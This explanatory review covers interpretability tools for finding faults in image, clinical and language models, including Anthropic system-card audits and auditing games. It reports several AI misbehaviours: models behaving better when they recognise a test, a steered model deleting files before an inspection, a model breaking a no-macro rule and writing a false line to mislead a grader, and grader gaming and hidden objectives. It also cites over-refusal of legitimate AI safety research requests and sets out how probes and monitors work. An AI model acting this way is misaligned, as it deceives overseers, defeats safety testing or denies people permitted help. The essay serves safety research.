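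The researchers built a training set in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A model trained on these pictures gave empty backgrounds the label of the matching animal 97% of the time, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The attributions correctly highlighted the background. The researchers also flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared the attributions for a mislabelled picture with those from a model that had learned its correct label. On a similarity index where identical images score 1, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly use the attributions to spot the wrong labels.

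Researchers imitated a software error in a trained network's weights by resetting its layers to random values, starting with the layers nearest the output. Some attribution methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same heatmap after these upper layers were reset, so they can't reveal damage to those layers.

To test whether explanations reveal faults in the inputs, the team gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things, such as birds and dogs. In some settings, the heatmaps looked much like those from a model trained on clothing. But for many of the methods, the two models' pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated, so a developer judging by eye could miss a difference that a simple calculation would detect.

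The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Each participant saw pictures, predictions and attributions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The three methods tested all start from gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. These were the median ratings:

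| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but most did so because its predictions were wrong. They gave the same reason for rejecting the model with reset weights and the one that received unfamiliar breeds. They disagreed about the model that relied on the background. Most said the attributions did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as that of the model with no fault.

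People could easily rely on the predictions because many of them can tell when a dog breed is mislabeled. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently on a task they know nothing about. Idahl and colleagues add that developers hardly need explanations to find faults that produce wrong predictions, since monitoring accuracy will reveal them. The background fault is a fairer test of explanations because the model makes correct predictions for the wrong reason, and the ratings for that fault were mixed.

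### When nobody mentions the signal

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who, unlike the researchers in the background experiment, don't know where to look for a fault. They imagine an engineer who receives a model that is meant to detect knee arthritis but relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, and ask whether explanations would alert her to the problem.

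The experiments used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays labelled by bone age. To plant a fault, the researchers altered every training image in one class and none in the others. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto all the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other planted signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

A model might ignore the planted signal, so the researchers needed to check that it had learned it. For a model f, a signal s and the class j that the signal goes with, they defined

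spurious score = P( f(x with s added) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

Here x is an image without the signal. Suppose the model classifies 100 untagged X-rays as something other than "before puberty". If adding the tag switches 90 of them to "before puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

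They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of model, using the same similarity index as before. On this index, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Measure | The two heatmaps it compares | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on a tagged X-ray; an ideal heatmap marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
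| Cause for concern | Spurious model and normal model, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Spurious model and normal model, both on a tagged X-ray | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

A high score is good on the first measure and bad on the other two. The heatmaps do mark the tag when it is in the picture (first row), but those from the normal model look moderately similar to those from the spurious one (third row). The methods tend to highlight the tag even when the model ignores it, so a developer who trusted the heatmap might try to repair a sound model. With the blurred background, no attribution method reliably revealed the fault, even to someone looking for it.

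The second row is meant to represent a developer who has never thought of the tag and is looking at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her. That is plausible for guided backpropagation, which scores 0.75. But the other three methods score below 0.4, which means that the two models' heatmaps look quite different. A better argument for their conclusion is that she has only one of the two models, so she can't compare its heatmap with a sound model's.

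The study also tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV, a concept method, takes example images of something a person has named, such as a tag, and measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but did not detect the blur. It can only test concepts that somebody supplies. Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, placed more tagged images near the top when the model relied on the tag. But to see this, a developer had to start from a tagged image and know that the tag mattered.

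Finally, 200 people rated models on the same scale of 1 to 5. About half had trained a model before. Some learned in advance about possible spurious signals, and the others (the "blinded" participants) did not. The table gives the median ratings.

| Information shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
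| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group to reject the spurious model had both a warning and TCAV. Even without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the spurious model a lower median rating (3) than people who saw only predictions (4), and the difference was statistically significant for all three explanation methods. But those shown influential training images also gave the normal model a median rating of 3, so they were more doubtful in general and did not tell the two models apart.

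One-point differences deserve some caution, because people who received a warning and saw only predictions preferred the spurious model to the normal one for no obvious good reason.

### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

On this evidence, heatmaps can help confirm that a model uses a visible signal, provided that the developer looks at images containing the signal and requests heatmaps for the right class. But if she can already name the signal, calculating the spurious score is a better option. She adds the signal to images that lack it and counts how many the model then classifies differently. This test works for blur as well as tags, needs no explanation method, and won't give a false alarm just because a tag is conspicuous. Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's teams both relied on edits of this kind to prove their claims.

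Explanations are therefore more valuable for suggesting what to test, and the 2022 experiment may be too pessimistic on this point. Its cause-for-concern measure assumes the developer looks only at images without the signal. But a spurious signal usually enters a model through its training data, and held-out cases from the same source will normally contain it too. Lapuschkin and colleagues came across the source tags this way. In the bank's case, every old loan file has a form number, so a developer could come across it without having suspected it beforehand.

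Finding a fault by reading explanations depends on the fault being common enough to turn up. The planted "movie" fault in the film reviews was so rare that a developer would need to read about 90 random explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Grouping similar heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, reduces the amount of reading. Idahl and colleagues consider this approach promising.

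The developer also has to recognise the fault when it appears. A heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. If the background is highlighted, the model could be responding to its colour, texture or blur. A highlighted hospital tag is much easier to interpret, because the developer can guess the problem immediately.

### Information that people cannot see

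Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to the 2022 study the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the study's measures were hard to interpret. They made artificial heatmaps for a simple task. Pure noise scored 0.965 on known signal detection and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000, so a useless explanation could look nearly perfect.

Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type to tell which type an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no information it can use.

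| Planted signal, in pictures of simple shapes | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concept method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

With heatmaps, the classifier did better than chance (accuracies of 0.59 to 0.69) even on pictures that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. Explanations therefore contain traces of a fault even where the 2022 study found they gave no useful warning.

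A developer couldn't easily use those traces. The classifier learned from 140 models labelled as faulty or not, and the faulty ones all had the same planted signal as the faulty ones in the test. Whoever built that training set had to know about the stripe already. Similarly, if the bank could train 70 loan models to rely on the form number, it would already know to test for that. An experiment closer to the developer's situation would train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then test whether it could recognise models that rely on noise.

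Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the information is "often imperceptible to human users". Their results are a reason to build better software for reading explanations, but they don't contradict the finding that people failed to reject the spurious models.

### What data scientists do with the tools

Most of these experiments used images, and many of the participants were not developers. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) instead studied data scientists working with a table of census records. The researchers first interviewed six practitioners about common problems in their work, then planted examples of those problems in the data. In one case, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a sharp peak at 38 in the model's predictions.

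Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model. Six had an additive model like the later pneumonia model, and five had SHAP explanations of a black-box model. On average, they found 2.5 of the six problems. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present day, but only four questioned the peak at 38. One noticed that three categories of government worker were the same category under different names.

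The test was lenient because the questions directed participants to the affected features, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the problem. The participants were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the peak at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted SHAP because it was publicly available and so must be doing something right.

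No group worked without a tool, so the study couldn't measure whether the tools helped or hindered. A plain histogram of ages might have revealed the peak more clearly than either tool. But the study does show that a chart can reassure people even when it contains evidence of a fault.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Some saw the real explanations, while others saw a version with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged version were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated the model just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a high rating for deployment. More experienced participants were less easily misled.

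Respondents with the additive model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP, and they found the task less demanding. This partly supports Rudin's case for readable models, though reading a chart correctly is only part of finding a fault. Respondents also worked from prepared charts and couldn't explore the data or the model, which made their task harder than a developer's.

### A language model as the auditor

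If people miss faults that explanations contain, a developer might give the search to a machine. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this with GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made three faulty copies of each. The 24 faults were of three kinds:

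- The model underestimated the risk for one group of patients. A patient in the group with a true prediction of 50% would get about 27%.
- A known risk factor had the opposite effect, much as asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients.
- The predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones were faulty. It could enter invented patients and see the predictions, but it could not see the weights or the files. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs on faulty models, and in 68 of those 69 it listed that fault first among the problems. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

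Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary script to look for the faults, and it found all 24. The script had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of fault and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of fault, so the experiment did not test whether it could find an unexpected kind.

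The reports also contained many false leads. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their preset test, which required a minimum average effect. Most of the reports that failed described a real problem that was small or affected only some patients. For 15% of the checkable reports, they found no such problem in the model.

GPT-6 Astra had the most trouble with the sound models. It listed an average of 17 problems per run for them, compared with 10 for the faulty models, and judged the model sound in only 3 of the 24 runs. In 11 of those runs, even the first problem listed wasn't in the model, so a developer who doesn't know whether a model is faulty can't assume that the first item is serious. She can check each item with a few queries, and Liu and Yang suggest having a program do this before a person reads the list.

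They also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks. They asked it for a formula that reproduced each network's predictions, and calculated R², the share of the variation in those predictions that the formula captured. The average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. Neither network had a planted fault, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weights would have helped it find one.

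## How do developers of large language models use interpretability?

Developers of large language models mostly examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. A model's billions of weights stay the same whatever a user types, so reading them reveals little about any one reply. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as long lists of numbers that come between the words going in and the words coming out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports much of its work on activations in system cards, the documents it publishes about its tests of each new model.

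### Tools that read and change activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one activation per token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. A single number seldom means anything by itself, so researchers look for weighted sums of the numbers, called directions, that rise and fall with the presence of some concept.

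The simplest tool is a linear probe. It takes in one activation and gives out a score for one property that the developer has chosen in advance, such as whether the text asks for something dangerous. For an activation h, the score is

w · h + b,

where w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The developer collects activations from texts with and without the property, then fits w and b to separate them. If an activation had only three numbers, (0.5, 0.2, 0.9), and the weights were (2, −1, 0) with b = 0, the score would be 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. Like TCAV in the image experiments, a probe can only look for something that somebody has named. A high score also shows only that the activation contains the information, and the model may not use it.

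A sparse autoencoder needs no such list of properties. It takes in an activation and gives out a short list of active features, with a strength for each. (These features are directions inside the model, unlike the income and debt figures that go into a loan model.) During training, it learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation as

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

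where c is a constant and nearly all the strengths a₁, a₂, … are zero. Nobody decides beforehand what the features will represent. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, checks which output words it promotes, and writes a label. The label is an interpretation and can be wrong.

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Developers choose a direction v and a strength α, then replace the activation h with h + αv. A negative α suppresses the direction. Developers often get v by running the model on a contrastive pair, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario.", and subtracting one activation from the other. Like pasting a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, steering tests whether something affects the output. A strong enough push in any direction can garble the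 text, so developers need to compare the results with those of pushes in random directions.

Developers can also compare a model's internals before and after a period of training. They save snapshots of the model during training, run two of them on the same texts, and apply the same sparse autoencoder to both sets of activations. This produces a list of the features whose average strength changed most, ranked by the size of the change. The comparison works only if the autoencoder can reconstruct both snapshots' activations about equally well.

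### Descriptions in plain language

Probes, sparse autoencoders and snapshot comparisons give out scores or lists of features, which somebody then has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that gives out sentences. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser takes in one activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. A reconstructor takes in only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which they measure as

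fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model. They then checked for such a code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the words' plain meaning.

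The descriptions still contain many false statements, and longer training did not reduce them much. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims against the text, but there is no such text for checking claims about the model's unwritten reasoning.

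Editing a description is an indirect way to test it. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, fed both versions to the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is decent evidence that the description had picked up something the model used.

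An activation oracle is a similar tool that answers questions about a given activation. This suits a developer who already has a specific suspicion. But the question can prompt the oracle to guess, so an unprompted mention of Russian, for example, is better evidence than a "yes" to "Is this user Russian?"

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first audit of a leading language model's internals before release. The audit focused on a problem with ordinary safety tests. As training progressed, the model wrote increasingly often that it was being tested, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful, so good test results might not carry over to real use. Developers can exclude transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but this is not enough if the model can recognise a test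 and behave differently without mentioning it.

The researchers first compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used scenarios that tempt the model to commit blackmail, fraud or sabotage. The ten features that had strengthened most included several related to fake or fictional content, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". On one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase. The lists also contained features for computer code and for colons in data files, and people had to decide which features deserved attention.

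A comparison of the model's outputs pointed the same way. Before choosing each token, a model gives every candidate a score. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models by choosing tokens with the score

new + α(new − old).

If a word scored 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, α = 1 would raise its score to 3. They applied this to Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model more often mentioned being tested, and frequently did so earlier in its reply.

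The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, and four came from contrastive pairs. The researchers counted misaligned actions, meaning harmful acts that the developer wants the model to avoid, such as deleting evidence. "Honeypots" in the table are artificial scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions with one direction suppressed |
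|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the synthetic honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often. In one scenario, the model worked for a company whose techniques it had leaked to students, and it could delete the files before an inspection. Without steering, it refused to do so and didn't mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This is some evidence that the unsteered model refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it didn't write that it had.

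As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less, but took no misaligned actions. The effect of suppressing the chosen features was therefore probably not due to the size of the disturbance alone. The control is less convincing for the four contrastive directions, whose strengths varied and were set by a different rule. Anthropic had also tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without ruining the model's writing.

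Two other explanations are hard to exclude. A direction might represent both test recognition and ethical caution, so suppressing it would remove both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the contrastive prompts nor the texts that activated the features were about good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion case, the model never discussed whether to delete the files, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in such a scenario.

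The researchers also tested, without steering, whether the four main features predicted the model's behaviour in 1,000 replies from the earlier snapshot. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. They therefore explain little of why the model behaved well in some replies and badly in others.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It did not think this explained all of the improvement, because even the steered model misbehaved no more than its predecessors. Without steering, Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions on about 11% of the synthetic honeypots and over 40% of the research-sabotage prompts. The company called for more realistic tests and recommended that audits of models' internals become a standard part of pre-release safety testing.

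Behavioural tests had already shown that the model often mentioned being tested. The interpretability work added an estimate of how much this awareness affected its behaviour, and evidence that it could do so even when the model didn't mention it. The work does not give a reliable estimate of misconduct in real use, where nobody alters the model's activations. Anthropic still released the model, and chose its safety level mainly by measuring dangerous capabilities, such as skills relevant to weapons and hacking.

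### The audits of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar steering experiment with four directions. Suppressing one moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. The other three directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. In three separate evaluations ("Research Sabotage", "Framing for Crimes" and "Blackmail"), misconduct stayed near zero throughout.

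Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase. Real users might get more help with misuse than the tests suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test might be one way the model recognises malicious requests. In that case, the suspicion would protect real users too, and suppressing it would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations.

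Natural-language autoencoders let developers look for signs that a model recognizes a test, without steering the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to describe 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies, and counted a reply as test-aware if at least one description referred to a test. More than 5% of replies counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the tool flagged 2 of 50 sessions of real coding work by Anthropic's staff, both about designing evaluations.

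These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Describing 100 tokens instead of 50 would probably raise them. On a blackmail test, the tool flagged fewer replies than could be identified from the model's own writing, because most of the sampled tokens were far from the sentence about being tested. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like messages from real users lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged on all eleven. A developer could therefore use the tool to check whether a new test looks less artificial than an old one.

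The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, revealed a different kind of unwritten reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a task that prohibited macros, which are small automated routines. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations presented the false line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone who read the script could see the broken rule and the false line. The descriptions added a likely motive, which is the hardest part to verify.

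The researchers tested this kind of reasoning on a simpler task with Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, while hidden instructions promised a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. This increased odd answers more than steering in a random direction did. The result supports the tool's account of that task, but it doesn't establish what happened in Mythos Preview.

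By May 2026, examining activations had become part of the training process itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitoring system with four steps:

1. Choose concepts such as cheating, deception and distress, and find the sparse-autoencoder features that match them.
2. Regularly sample transcripts from post-training and record each feature's highest activation.
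3. Flag transcripts in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. Have a Claude model group and filter the flagged transcripts, then have people read the worst.

Monitoring the model's internal features revealed cases where it wrote code to pass one narrow test instead of doing what the user had asked. Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems found this way. This is the clearest statement in these system cards that internal monitoring changed how a model was trained. Anthropic never trained the model directly on the feature readings. Doing so could have lowered the readings without removing the behaviour, so developers could no longer have relied on them to detect it.

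The company also had a Claude model use interpretability tools to investigate suspicious transcripts. In one, a user asked for a description of an image that wasn't there, and the model made up a description. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, but a "missing attachment" feature was active. A developer could spot the invention from the transcript alone. The feature helps distinguish a model that didn't register the missing image from one that did and answered anyway, and those faults may need different repairs.

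Anthropic then applied a natural-language autoencoder to tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5% of them, the company found signs of reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned. In about 0.5% of all episodes, the reasoning seemed aimed at gaming the grader. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary and does not trust the exact rates. If they are even roughly right, a developer who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some of these cases.

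The steering results for Opus 4.8 are harder to interpret than the earlier ones. Suppressing three directions related to testing increased deception and other misconduct. But steering with random directions also increased misconduct, though less, and one random direction reduced mentions of testing about as much as the testing directions did. All the steering made the model's writing worse. General damage to the model therefore explains part of these changes, but it is unclear how much.

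Anthropic also used the three directions as probes to measure how closely its tests resembled real coding sessions by its staff. Even among the most realistic tests, only about 30% scored at or below the median real session, compared with the roughly 50% expected if tests were indistinguishable from real work. The company released Opus 4.8 and described test recognition and reasoning about graders as trends to watch.

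### From a strange reply to its cause

Developers also use these tools to diagnose specific faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic reports that an activation oracle and a sparse-autoencoder feature both pointed to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

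The pattern suggested that somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, so that the model had learned to guess each user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched for such records and found them. Searching the data is a much better check than reading the activations again, because the records exist even if the tool is faulty. To confirm that these records caused the problem, a developer could train one copy of the model with them and one without, and count the foreign-language replies from each.

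A simple program that compares the language of each prompt with the language of its answer could have found the same records without reading any activations. But someone first had to think of looking for a mismatch, and the descriptions helped with that.

In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres, then answered 48. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with a wrong answer key, and here training had rewarded the model for answering 48. The researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, to trace the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An activation oracle also described 48 as the standard answer. The wrong key explains why the model would have memorised 48, and the internal analysis supports that explanation. A developer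 could have found the error in the key more directly by having someone solve the problem.

Internal evidence can also suggest the wrong cause at first. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 reports tool results accurately, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the calculator's. The deception-related features became active only after the model had written the answer, which suggests that it registered the mismatch but had not planned to mislead.

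The graph also relies on sparse-autoencoder features, so it is not fully independent evidence. Repeating the test with sums too hard for the model to do without the calculator would be a useful behavioural check. If the explanation is right, the model should then report the calculator's result.

A fourth diagnosis concerned excessive refusals. Earlier Claude models had declined around 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and Opus 4.6 still declined 14%. In a representative case, features for harmful and deceptive requests became active while the model was still reading the prompt. This fits the explanation that the model mistook the request for misuse, and makes it less likely that the model invented an excuse afterwards. The researchers could also get around many refusals by rewording the request, which supports the same diagnosis without evidence from inside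 the model.

All four cases come from the company that built the models and most of the tools. The company chose which cases to publish, so they don't show how many investigations produced nothing useful. No second team worked on the same faults without access to the activations, which would be the obvious way to measure whether the tools saved time or found causes that other methods would have missed. The language-switching case is the strongest because the tool's output led to a specific prediction about the data that proved correct.

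### Probes on released models

After release, developers have far less time to examine each reply. Running a natural-language autoencoder on every token would generate paragraphs of text for each word a user reads. A linear probe needs much less computation. The model has already computed the activation, so a probe on a list of 5,000 numbers adds only about 5,000 multiplications per token, compared with the billions that the model itself needs. Anthropic and Google both use probes to help catch dangerous requests.

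Accuracy is a bigger difficulty than cost, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking all of them would annoy many ordinary users, so a developer can instead send the flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate classifier, which would need to read only about one conversation in 900. The developer also has to test the probe on realistic traffic, since a probe trained on short messages may fail on long conversations or when users try to evade it.

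A probe used in this way gives the developer only a score and gives the user no explanation. Its value depends on whether it detects more dangerous requests, or raises fewer false alarms, than a text classifier that uses the same amount of compute.

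## Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods at auditing language models?

Anthropic's diagnoses had no comparison group. An auditing game provides one. Researchers plant a behaviour in a language model, such as a habit of flattering users, and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The auditors may be people or AI agents. Since the researchers know the answer, they can mark each audit right or wrong and score a tool by its uplift:

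uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

If auditors find the behaviour in 50 of 100 audits with a tool and 40 of 100 without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if both groups have the same time and the same freedom to question the model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early auditing game with human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had a hidden aim of getting high marks from whatever graded it, even if that meant doing the task worse. Three of the four teams found this aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with black-box access, who saw only the models' inputs and outputs, could not identify models that underperformed on purpose.

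Four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helps, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Success also doesn't prove that a team needed to look inside the model. In a 2025 online discussion, Marks said that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning and doesn't use activations, had been a good baseline in his game.

### An agent with thirteen sets of tools

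Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They built 56 models by training each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours ranged from flattery, which shows in most conversations, to a political preference that appears only on certain topics. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and half from documents describing it. All of them also received either weaker or stronger training that made them less likely to admit the behaviour.

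The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent worked in 13 configurations. In the baseline, it could only chat with the model and set the model's standing instructions. The other 12 each added one tool. The agent audited each model 16 times per configuration, which gave 896 audits for each configuration.

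Three black-box tools let the agent depart from the usual chat format by having the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or complete a reply whose first words the agent had chosen (prefilling). Each tool also had a version in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
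| Text continuation, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words they would produce if they were the last layer's. The tools' average uplift depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

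| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average uplift of white-box tools, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | about 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The best black-box tool, text continuation with a helper, also gave uneven results. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits on the easiest models, which had been trained on documents and so tended to produce them. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

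The ranking partly reflects how much help came with each tool. Without the helper, the three black-box tools gave no uplift. Most of the white-box tools read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the helper could adapt its inputs to hints from the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues spent several rounds of work filtering the white-box output, but a helper that chose prompts for a sparse autoencoder might have improved that output further. The results are a good reason to try varied prompts first, but weaker evidence that the activations contain less useful information than the model's replies.

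### Evidence that the auditor can't use

Sparse autoencoders did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in only 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. (Activation oracles led to success in 14 of the 16 audits and two of the black-box tools in 15.)

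Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its solutions. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The features suggested a topic, but the agent still had to think of the specific misconduct. An auditor who already suspects cheating can confirm it with a few problems, but without that suspicion there are thousands of possible questions to ask.

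Tools can also waste an auditor's time. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. In two-thirds of the audits where plain text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

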